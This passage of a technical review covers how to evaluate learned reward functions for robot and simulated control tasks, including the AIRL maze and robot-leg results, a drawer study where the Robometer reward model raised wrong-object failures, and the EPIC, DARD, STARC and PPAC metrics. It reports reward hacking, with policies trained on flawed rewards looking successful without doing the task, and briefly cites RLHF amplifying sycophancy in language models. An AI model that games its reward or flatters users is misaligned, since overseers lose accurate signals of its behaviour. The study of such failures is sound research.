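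Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed AIRL to avoid this. AIRL trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the policy's, while the policy learns to fool the classifier. The classifier relies on a function with two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The $h$ terms absorb the shaping, and $g$ is kept as the reward. Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic with sufficiently connected states. They also proved that a reward must depend only on the state to give the right policy under every possible change in how the environment responds to actions.

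Experiments with AIRL tested whether learned rewards generalise by changing the environment and training new policies on the frozen rewards. One experiment moved the wall of a maze, and only policies trained on the reward from AIRL's state-only version consistently reached the goal. Another disabled and shrank two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. Policies trained on the state-only reward learned to crawl forwards and earned an average return of 130.3, compared with 315.5 for the ground-truth reward. A policy that had learned to run on all four legs using GAIL, an imitation learning method, scored −58.8. The learned reward transferred better than the policy, but it produced only 41% of the return that the ground-truth reward did.

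The method that scored highest on the undamaged robot would have been the wrong choice for the damaged one. On the undamaged robot, GAIL scored 1,358.7, AIRL with a state-and-action reward 1,238.6 and AIRL with a state-only reward 1,089.3, but only AIRL with a state-only reward could get the damaged robot to move forwards.

Gleave and colleagues later repeated the maze test with less success. Policies retrained on the state-only AIRL reward failed in both the original maze (−27.3) and the changed one (−22.7). In the changed maze, policies trained on the ground truth scored −6.59 and those trained on the reward learned from preferences scored −5.04. Because the AIRL reward had already failed in the original maze, its failure in the changed maze is not evidence of a specific problem with transfer. Evaluators should therefore run the retraining test in the original environment first. The disagreement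 with Fu and colleagues also suggests that the proof's ideal conditions are hard to meet in practice, since a reward model can learn the right values only for states that appear in its data.

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses random matrix theory to study when AIRL's rewards transfer. It still relies on the same restriction, that the true reward depends only on the state, and in its account AIRL even then identifies the reward only up to a constant. That constant can matter in a new environment if the policy can affect when an episode ends, because a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones.

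### How much a success should count

A success is strong evidence for a reward only if a flawed reward would probably have failed the same test. Bayes' rule expresses this as

$$\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{flawed}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{flawed})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{sound})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{flawed})}$$

Suppose half of all candidate rewards are sound, and sound rewards pass 90% of the time in both the original environment and a changed one. If flawed rewards pass 60% of the time in the original environment, a pass there raises the probability that a reward is sound from 50% to only 60%. If flawed rewards pass only 10% of the time in the changed environment, a pass there raises the probability from 50% to 90%. Nobody knows the true percentages, but the example shows why a harder test can be more informative than another run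 of an easy one. If the original environment never exposes a flaw, every additional run there will pass too.

Policy training is a fairly demanding test in one respect, because the learner searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matches the ground truth everywhere except near one spot in the maze, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. An expert never goes near that spot and random exploration rarely reaches it, so Mirage would look almost perfect on data from either. But policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4, far below the −5.19 of policies trained on the ground truth.

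A learner that explored less might have missed the spot and reached the goal. Gleave and colleagues conclude that any test that treats the reward as a black box, including policy training, gives information only about the transitions it visits. Evaluators can cover more transitions by starting some training episodes in unusual states, such as on the far side of the wall or with the object already dropped.

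### Finding the cause of a failure

Ibarz and colleagues list four possible causes of poor scores: the reward model did not fit the data, the agent did not maximise the learned reward, people gave wrong labels, or people wanted something different from what the success metric measures. As an example of the last cause, the human judge in Montezuma's Revenge penalised the character's death, which does not lower the game score.

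When the original policy succeeded and a retrained one failed, the evaluator can score episodes from both policies with the frozen reward. The comparison separates two kinds of failure:

| Return under the learned reward | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The failed policy earns more | The reward prefers the wrong behaviour | Collect comparisons that include this behaviour, then refit the reward |
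| The failed policy earns less | Training did not find the behaviour that the reward prefers | Train for longer, improve exploration or start from a partly skilled policy |

The three Atari failures belong in the top row because the learned reward rose while the game score fell. McKinney and colleagues' explanation for HalfCheetah would fit the bottom row if the reward is highest for good running but provides little guidance to a policy early in training.

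A result in the bottom row does not rule out a problem with the reward. If a control arm trained on the ground-truth reward succeeds from the same random start, the learned reward is harder to learn from than the true one. If policies that start with some skill also succeed when trained on the learned reward, it is still usable for fine-tuning, but not for training from scratch.

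## When a failure grows together with task success

Training on a learned reward can raise the success rate and, in the same runs, make one kind of failure more common. The policy-training test misses this because a success rate counts all failures alike. In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues found that training on the reward model Robometer raised their robot's success rate but also made the robot open the wrong drawer much more often.

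### The drawer experiment

A simulated robot arm stands in front of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. The instruction is to open the middle drawer. Luo and colleagues used the simulator's record of the drawers' positions to put every attempt into one of three classes:

- **Success:** the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open.
- **Wrong-object failure:** the task fails, and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further.
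- **Other failure:** every other unsuccessful attempt. Most of these make little progress.

Robometer's only inputs are camera images and the instruction, so this classification is independent of the reward. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained the model to estimate progress and success, using more than a million recordings of robots and people. The drawer experiment used the frozen model, and the only reward for each episode was the model's estimated probability of success in the last of eight frames.

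The team started with a policy learned from demonstrations and trained it with Robometer's reward in five runs of 5,040 episodes each. Five control runs used the same algorithm and budget, but their reward was how far the middle drawer had opened, as a fraction of the required 54 mm. The team then evaluated the starting policy and all ten final policies on the same 512 seeds.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
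|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| Trained on Robometer | 27% | 25% | 48% |
| Control arm | 31% | 16% | 53% |

Under Robometer, success rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. In the control arm, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by 1.6, though the latter increase was within the margin of error.

Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs and changed by −0.4 to +4.1 points in the five control runs. Because the two ranges do not overlap, a permutation test gives p = 0.008, the lowest possible with five runs per reward. After three more runs with each reward, the ranges still did not overlap, and the p-value fell to 0.0002.

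The policies in both arms ended at about the same Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy, so a larger overall change during training doesn't seem to explain why the Robometer policies picked up more side effects. The result doesn't depend on the 20 mm threshold, since any threshold from 5 to 40 mm gives a similar difference.

In a second study, with a different drawer layout and starting policy, most new wrong-object failures replaced other kinds of failure rather than successes. Luo and colleagues compared 2,560 pairs of attempts, each pair run from the same seed before and after training on Robometer. In 189 pairs, another kind of failure became a wrong-object failure, while only 45 successes did. In 302 pairs, another kind of failure became a success. Success therefore rose throughout training, and an evaluator looking for a drop from peak to final performance would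 have found none.

### A second reward model and a physical robot

RoboReward-8B had the same effect. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (*RoboReward*, 2026) had tried to make the model attend to instructions by pairing videos of successful attempts with instructions that the attempts did not fulfil. But three training runs with the model raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-object failures by 11.6 points. After training, failures from opening the wrong drawer were slightly more common than successes.

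Liang and colleagues had already noticed that a smaller RoboReward model often gave its top score for unrelated behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object, and so reinforced it. They presented Robometer as the more reliable signal, but the drawer results show that it can have the same fault.

The team also ran the simulation-trained policies on a physical arm and a matching cabinet, without further training. They tested the starting policy and three policies from each arm, with 120 trials per condition:

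| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Control arm | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two rewards differ by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. Their success rates differ by 2.5 points, with a 95% interval that easily includes zero. An evaluator who recorded only success would have found no clear difference between the rewards.

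### Why the ranking score missed it

Before training a policy, evaluators often check whether a reward model ranks successes above failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Robometer had a seemingly good AUROC of 0.850 on the starting policy's 512 attempts.

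That figure is an average over two comparisons, weighted by how common each kind of failure is. Wrong-object failures made up 72 of the 424 failures, or 17%. Robometer's AUROC was 0.539 for successes against wrong-object failures and 0.914 for successes against other failures, so the overall figure is

$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 = 0.850$$

Robometer ranked successes well above other failures but could barely distinguish successes from wrong-object failures. The overall score is insensitive to how Robometer ranks wrong-object failures. It would have been 0.76 if Robometer had ranked them all above every success, and 0.93 if it had ranked them all below. Average prediction error, which Lee and colleagues use, can also hide poor performance on a small class of failures.

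To find out what Robometer was responding to, Luo and colleagues scored the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", every class scored close to zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top one averaged 0.60. Robometer evidently recognised the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named.

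Liang and colleagues included mismatched instructions in Robometer's training but drew them from across the whole dataset, so most were probably much easier to spot than the difference between two drawers in one cabinet. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

### Which outcomes training makes more common

A simple model of training explains why both successes and wrong-object failures increased. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

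$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation. Treat the policy as a probability distribution over complete attempts $\tau$. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each probability is zero, with a constant $\mu$ to keep the total equal to 1:

$$r(\tau) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)} + 1\right) - \mu = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

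Here $Z$ is another constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Training multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor that grows with its reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating the starting policy on the evidence in the reward.

Adding up the attempts in an outcome class $c$ gives the new frequency of that class:

$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}\mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]}$$

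To see what happens first, take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to $1/\beta$ at zero, where the policy has not yet moved:

$$\left.\frac{d \log p_\beta(c)}{d(1/\beta)}\right|_{1/\beta=0} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r\mid c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]$$

Under weak optimisation, a class of attempts becomes more common exactly when its mean reward is above the mean over all the starting policy's attempts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the same condition for language models that learn to agree with users' false beliefs.

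On the drawer task, Robometer's mean reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 over all attempts. The initial growth rates are therefore $0.64 - 0.32 = 0.32$ for successes and $0.61 - 0.32 = 0.29$ for wrong-object failures. Other failures averaged about 0.18, below the overall mean, so they become rarer. Successes scored slightly higher than wrong-object failures, but both scored so far above other failures that they grow almost equally fast.

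The table follows this through under the simplifying assumption that every attempt receives exactly the mean reward of its class:

| Penalty $\beta$ | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 69% | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 23% | 47% | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 48% | 33% | 19% | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 2% | 0.62 |
| 0.02 | 85% | 15% | 0% | 0.64 |

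Wrong-object failures increase until the policy's mean reward reaches 0.61, which is the average reward for those failures. After that, their reward is below the mean and they start to decline. The success rate rises throughout the table, so it would not reveal the problem at any stage.

### How well the model fits real training

Real scores vary within each class, and this variation matters more as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose 10% of wrong-object failures score 1 and the rest score 0, while every other attempt scores 0.3. The wrong-object mean is 0.1, so weak optimisation makes these failures rarer. At $\beta = 0.2$, however, their average weight $e^{r/\beta}$ is 15.7, compared with 4.5 for the other attempts, so they become more common.

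Luo and colleagues avoided the simplification by reweighting the starting policy's 512 actual scores until the mean reward had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, and the measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. The prediction was less accurate for a reward from a success classifier trained on simulator labels, with a predicted rise in success of 33 points and a measured rise of 16. Reweighting only changes how often existing behaviours occur, so it misses the new ones that training creates.

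The drawer runs also limited the size of each update, which only approximates a penalty on the distance from the starting policy. In addition, a neural network uses the same parameters in every situation, so learning in one can change behaviour in another. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, measured this with a small language model and 64 multiplication problems, where a faulty checker accepted one wrong answer to each problem. The reweighting formula predicted that the wrong answers' share of accepted answers would stay at about 13%. It fell to 2.5% when very few problems shared the same accepted error, because training on the problems that rejected that error made it less likely on all of them. When all 64 problems accepted the same error, the share averaged 16%, and with a higher learning rate it rose by 60 points. The mean-reward condition is therefore useful for predicting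 the course of training, but it can fail.

The same formula applies when success falls. If wrong-object failures score highest, strong optimisation replaces successes with them. This happened when Luo and colleagues used a simpler training method that only chose among 24 fixed noise inputs to a frozen policy. In two runs on the drawer task, successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. An ordinary policy-training test would catch this, although the fault in the reward is worse than when failures and successes rise together.

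Wrong-object failures rose clearly in 11 of the 29 combinations of task, reward, algorithm and run that the team tested with the simpler method.

### Predictions on a stacking task

The drawer explanation came after the results, so predicting new results is a fairer test of the model. In the team's second task, the robot must put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that is either blue or almost the same red. In a wrong-object failure, the robot stacks the decoy instead.

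The starting policy mostly picked a cube by its position, whatever its colour. If the policy learns to prefer one position, it stacks the cube there more often and the other cube less often. Wrong-object stacks therefore trade off against correct stacks, so the relevant comparison is between their mean rewards. Robometer tended to score stacks made from the second position higher.

Before training, Luo and colleagues made a prediction for each of three arrangements and then trained three policies on Robometer in each:

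| Arrangement | Mean reward, wrong stacks | Mean reward, correct stacks | Prediction for wrong stacks | Wrong stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target in first position, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Target in second position, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target in first position, both decoys in training | About 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

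All three predictions were correct. In the first arrangement, training on true success eliminated the wrong stacks, so the increase came from Robometer.

These results also show how much the prediction depends on identifying what competes with what. The mean reward over all attempts was between 0.30 and 0.34 in every arrangement, so the comparison used for the drawers would have predicted an increase in all three, but only one showed an increase.

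### A check before training

The condition depends only on the starting policy's behaviour, so an evaluator can check a reward before training anything on it:

1. Run the starting policy on the evaluation seeds.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the candidate reward.
4. Compare the mean reward of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

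This took 120 to 512 attempts in the team's studies, at most about a tenth of the 5,040 in one training run. On a physical robot, a person can label a few hundred videos by hand.

The check was correct in all nine studies, and the team made seven of those predictions before training. But the studies cover only two tasks, and most use some form of Robometer, so they are weaker evidence than nine unrelated tests would be.

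The check also cannot detect a failure that the starting policy never produces. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 attempts, 512 attempts have a 60% chance of missing it. A policy with random initial weights may never open any drawer, which leaves nothing to score.

### Changing the reward

If the check predicts an increase in failures, training more gently does not solve the problem. Wrong-object failures grew at every checkpoint as the policies moved away from the starting policy, so a shorter run would have produced fewer new failures but also less improvement. Subtracting the score for the instruction "open the top drawer" did not work either, because the resulting score ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

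Luo and colleagues instead removed the credit for moving the wrong object. After each attempt, they restored the simulator to its state at each of the eight frames, returned every object not named in the instruction to its original position, and rendered the image again. Robometer then scored the edited frames. An attempt that had opened only the upper drawer now looked as if nothing had moved.

On the drawer task, this lowered the mean reward of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall mean of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61. Three training runs on the new reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as the control arm. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, policies trained this way succeeded about as often as the original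 Robometer policies but had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the originals.

Two controls support the team's explanation. Rendering the frames again without resetting the objects did not help, so the benefit came from the reset. A cruder rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. Nearly all successful attempts had nudged another drawer slightly, so the rule withheld the reward from good behaviour.

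The repair needs a simulator during training. Engineers who have one can often compute success directly, as in the control arm, without a learned reward. The repair is most useful when writing a success condition for every task would take too long but listing the objects each instruction names is easy. It might also cause errors in tasks where the robot has to move an unnamed obstacle, because the edited images would put the obstacle back.

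### Reporting failures by class

The cost of a wrong-object failure determines whether training on Robometer improved the policy at all. Let a success be worth 1, a wrong-object failure cost $c$ and any other failure cost nothing. The change in average value per attempt is

$$0.102 - 0.109\,c$$

This is negative if $c$ is above 0.94. If opening the wrong drawer does about as much harm as opening the right one does good, the training had no net benefit, even though success rose by more than half. On the physical robot, success rose by 6.7 points and wrong-object failures by 15.8, so the break-even value of $c$ is only 0.42. Readers can make this calculation for their own use of the robot only if the evaluator reports the classes separately.

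Kress-Gazit and colleagues want descriptions of failures to include how often each kind occurs. In their bowl-pushing trials, six policies learned from the same demonstrations, but one missed the bowl nine times and three never missed it. Evaluators comparing rewards should report how often each kind of failure occurs with the starting policy, the learned reward and the control arm. The control arm shows which increases in failures come from the learned reward and which would occur with any reward.

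Some evaluation tools already distinguish between types of failure. *SC3-Eval* (2026) classifies each attempt by the first requirement it violates: following the instruction, lifting the object or placing it. Opening the wrong drawer would count as a failure to follow the instruction. *SPECOLA* (2026) measures how close an attempt came to meeting each requirement. In its bowl-stacking example, one policy's six failures all received the same partial score from the benchmark, although two had gone wrong in opposite ways.

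Such classes help only if the evaluator thinks of the right ones. Luo and colleagues knew to look for wrong-object failures, but a fault they hadn't thought of would have stayed among the other failures. Evaluators can find unnamed classes with little effort by watching the attempts that the learned reward scores highest, because training favours similar behaviour. In the study with the second drawer layout, 13 of the 16 attempts with the highest Robometer scores were wrong-object failures, so anyone who watched those 16 videos would have seen the robot opening the wrong drawer.

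## Predicting task success without training a policy

Testing a learned reward by training policies on it takes a lot of compute, so researchers have proposed measures that compare the reward directly with a known reward, people's preferences or labelled recordings. Such a measure can replace policy training as a test only if it predicts which rewards will lead to task success.

### EPIC: distance from a known reward

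Subtracting one reward's values from another's is a poor way to compare them, because doubling a reward changes its values but not which policy is best. Two rewards with almost the same values can also rank policies in opposite orders, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues point out in *STARC* (2023). This happens when the two are made by multiplying the same reward by a tiny positive number and by the negative of that number.

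Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore differences that cannot change the optimal policy. It works in four steps:

1. Collect a dataset of transitions, each consisting of a state $s$, an action $a$ and the next state $s'$.
2. Remove any potential shaping from both rewards.
3. Calculate the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over the dataset.
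4. Convert the correlation into a distance, $D = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

For step 2, let $u(x)$ be the average reward for moving from state $x$ to a state drawn at random from the dataset, with a random action, and let $\bar u$ be the average of $u$ over the dataset's states. The adjusted reward is

$$R_{\text{adj}}(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,u(s') - u(s) - \gamma\,\bar u$$

This removes shaping because the amounts that shaping adds to the four terms sum to zero. Let $m$ be the average potential over the dataset's states. Shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the first term, and $\gamma^2 m - \gamma\Phi(s')$, $\Phi(s) - \gamma m$ and $\gamma m - \gamma^2 m$ to the other three.

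Pearson correlation ignores positive rescaling and constant shifts, so rewards that differ only in these ways have a distance of 0. Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of 0.71 and exactly opposite ones a distance of 1. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits regret, which is the true return lost by following the best policy for the learned reward $R_B$ instead of the best policy for the true reward $R_A$:

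$$G_{R_A}(\pi_A^*) - G_{R_A}(\pi_B^*) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D(R_A,R_B)$$

The factor $K$ depends on how well the dataset covers the two policies' behaviour. It must be large enough that, at every time step, neither policy makes any transition more than $K$ times as often as it occurs in the dataset. If a policy makes a transition that the dataset lacks, the bound gives no guarantee.

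The bound is loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and true rewards of +1 or −1, it is at least 1,600 times the distance, even with the best possible coverage ($K = 1$). No two policies can differ by more than 200 in return, so the bound is uninformative for any distance above 0.125. It implies that regret shrinks to zero as the distance does, but whether a distance of 0.1 is small enough must be tested experimentally.

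### How well EPIC predicted training

Gleave and colleagues compared distances with training results in their simulated maze, where returns closer to zero are better. They calculated each distance on data from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. "Regression" is a reward model fitted directly to the true reward's values.

| Reward | Distance, random data | Distance, expert data | Distance, mixed data | Return of trained policies |
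|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

EPIC separated the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones on all three datasets, but the returns fall into two widely separated groups, so the experiment shows little about whether EPIC can rank rewards of similar quality. In the maze with the moved wall, policies trained on the preference reward did better than those trained on the regression reward (−5.04 against −6.30), although the preference reward was farther from the true reward.

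Only the mixed data revealed the hidden flaw in Mirage, because the expert part often took the agent around the wall and the random part then made it wander. An evaluator who doesn't know where the flaw is should therefore use data from several kinds of policy.

The calculation is cheap. For a set of hand-written rewards on a simple task, a rough estimate of EPIC took 17 seconds.

### DARD and STARC

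EPIC combines states at random, so it evaluates the reward model on impossible transitions, such as a robot jumping across a room. The reward model was not trained on such transitions, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) proposes DARD, which requires a transition model to choose plausible next states and gives up EPIC's robustness to changes in how the environment works.

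On Reacher, in which a simulated arm moves to a target, DARD ranked a regression reward and a preference reward correctly, and EPIC did not. Policies trained on the regression reward earned an average return of 82.3, and those trained on the preference reward earned 32.8. EPIC put the preference reward closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165, against 0.182 for the regression reward. DARD put the regression reward closer, at 0.050 against 0.064. These figures are averages over five repetitions of the whole process, including reward learning.

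The sizes of the distances are harder to use. On Reacher, return collapsed with a reward at a DARD distance of 0.064, while on a navigation task, policies trained on a preference reward at a distance of 0.110 outperformed those trained on the true reward. No single threshold would have separated good rewards from bad ones on both tasks. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD is sensitive to noise when neighbouring transitions have similar rewards, as often happens with smooth robot rewards and short time steps.

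STARC is a family of distances that also ignores changes to the rewards of individual outcomes if the expected reward of each action stays the same. A STARC distance bounds the worst-case regret from above and below, up to constant factors, for any pair of policies, not only optimal ones. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. EPIC has no such lower bound, and no distance that does not depend on the environment could have one. For example, if every action leads to a random state, all policies earn the same return, so even a very inaccurate reward function causes no regret.

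Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. Their correlation with the regret of optimal policies was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. But changing how EPIC measured the size of rewards and differences reduced its correlation to 0.052.

These environments are small enough to calculate distances exactly. On Reacher, the team had to estimate STARC from samples, and the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.90, although the correct value is 0. The estimate adds up absolute differences, so random errors accumulate instead of cancelling. It still ranked the shaped copy closer to the true reward than three other rewards, including the exact opposite of the true reward, which had a distance of 1.71.

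All three distances also don't measure how easy a reward is to learn from. In the navigation task, policies trained on the true reward earned 9.61 and those trained on a shaped version earned 12.0, although EPIC and DARD both correctly gave the two rewards a distance of zero. The two rewards have the same optimal policies, but a learner with a limited training budget did better with the shaped one.

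The biggest limitation of EPIC, DARD and STARC is that they all require a known ground-truth reward to measure distance from. Benchmarks can provide one, which lets these metrics screen many reward-learning methods with little computation, but for a task such as folding laundry, the reward is being learned because none was available. Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a substitute reward to a large set of human data and measuring distances from that. Because EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, if the substitute is within 0.05 of the ground truth, a candidate within 0.10 of the substitute is within 0.15 of the ground truth. But verifying the 0.05 still requires some access to the ground truth.

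### Agreement with people's rankings

The trajectory alignment coefficient replaces the true reward with human judgement. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues introduced it in 2025, in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. A person ranks attempts, or sets of attempts, and the candidate reward ranks the same ones by their return. The coefficient is Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings. If there are no ties, it is

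$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If the reward agrees with the person on five of the six pairs formed by four attempts and disagrees on one, the coefficient is $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$. Like EPIC, the coefficient doesn't change under shaping or positive rescaling of the reward. In a study with 11 practitioners, people who could see the coefficient were better at picking rewards that trained successful policies.

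Wang and colleagues argue that pairwise comparisons are too coarse to separate a good reward from an excellent one. Their metric, PPAC (Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient), builds a longer ranking out of pairs of preferred and rejected attempts:

1. Estimate from the preferred attempts how valuable each action is to an expert, using an imitation learning method.
2. Train a first policy to copy the rejected attempts.
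3. Improve it in small steps by giving more weight to actions that the expert estimate favours:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s) \propto \pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{\hat A_k(s,a)/\alpha}$$

4. Select $K$ of the resulting policies, run them from the starting states in the dataset, and rank them by their return under the candidate reward.
5. Calculate Spearman's rank correlation between that ranking and the order in which the policies were produced, and average it over the starting states.

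Here $\hat A_k$ estimates how much better an action is than policy $k$'s average choice, and $\alpha$ controls the step size. With five policies, swapping two adjacent ones lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9. The sequence of policies needs to be built only once, and each new reward is then used just to score the policies' attempts.

Wang and colleagues proved that every step improves the policy under the true reward, but the proof requires exact updates and strong assumptions about the data. All preferred attempts must come from one expert policy that is optimal under the true reward, and all rejected attempts from one other policy. The comparisons that Christiano and colleagues collected would not meet these assumptions, because their clips came from a policy that kept changing, and the better of two clips could still be poor.

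The team tested PPAC on DoorKey and HalfCheetah with five rewards made to be progressively worse:

| Reward | Trajectory alignment, both tasks | PPAC, DoorKey | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

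PPAC ranked the rewards in the intended order, but the trajectory alignment coefficient could not separate the first four. The test was hard for the coefficient because every comparison paired an attempt by a successful policy with one by a half-trained policy. Human rankings of more varied attempts would give it more information for telling the rewards apart.

The order in the table comes from how Wang and colleagues built the rewards, not from the success of policies trained on them. The experiment therefore does not show that PPAC predicts task success. A small bonus for a second goal might barely affect a trained policy, in which case the drop from 0.98 to 0.64 would be misleading.

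The scores in the bottom row are also suspect, because an uninformative reward should score about zero on average. The −0.94 on DoorKey may arise because a positive constant reward would favour long episodes, and worse policies take longer. On HalfCheetah, the policies improve gradually from mediocre to expert, and many features of their movement probably change steadily as they do. A random reward that happens to favour one of those features could score close to −1, as here, or close to 1.

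Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score supports a reward only for the behaviour the data cover. Mirage would probably pass, since none of the policies is likely to visit its flawed spot.

### Accuracy on labelled robot videos

For reward models that watch videos, the simplest check is to compare their scores with labels on recordings they have not seen. Lee and colleagues measured the mean absolute error on a five-point scale of progress:

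$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert \hat r_i - r_i\rvert$$

One study fine-tuned a vision-language model to score attempts at three simulated robot tasks and saved it at several stages. It then used these checkpoints and the original model as rewards for improving a partly trained policy. The models' accuracy on held-out videos had a correlation of 0.83 with the policies' performance.

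This result is direct evidence about task success, which the PPAC experiment lacks. But the reward models were checkpoints of a single model, from untrained to well trained. Early checkpoints are likely to be worse in every respect, so many measures of training progress would have correlated with policy performance. The result is weaker evidence that accuracy can rank finished reward models with different designs and faults.

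The team also built a benchmark, RoboRewardBench, from 2,831 episodes whose labels a person had checked. Among 22 models, their own RoboReward-8B had the lowest error, at 0.665, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 came 11th with 0.906. They used both models, and a human judge, to train a real robot arm on two tasks, with 20 trials per result:

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
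|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 5% | 10% |
| Human judge | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The policy trained with the more accurate model did better on both tasks. But with only two models, an irrelevant measure would predict the right order on both tasks a quarter of the time, if the tasks were independent. The human row is a control, so Gemini's 10% suggests that its reward was responsible.

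Other results agree less well with the benchmark. GPT-5 came third, with an error of 0.811, but when Schroeder and colleagues trained policies from scratch on its scores, many learned to look successful without doing the task. RoboReward-8B, which came first, increased wrong-object failures in Luo and colleagues' drawer task.

### Which kind of accuracy matters

Liang and colleagues evaluated Robometer with two metrics that can disagree. Value order correlation measures whether the reward rises over time in videos of successful attempts. Kendall's rank correlation measures whether final scores correctly rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task.

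A model that ignored the robot and counted frames would have a perfect value order correlation. The team fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model on a dataset of robot failures and got a similar result. Its value order correlation was 0.73, higher than the 0.65 of Robometer without fine-tuning, but its rank correlation was only 0.10, compared with Robometer's 0.44. The model had learned that successful videos show progress but could barely distinguish successes from failures.

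To see which improvements carried over to policy training, Liang and colleagues trained three versions of Robometer on data from one set of simulated tasks and evaluated them on another:

| Training of the reward model | Value order correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Progress labels and comparisons between attempts | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| The same, with failed attempts added | 0.98 | 0.92 |

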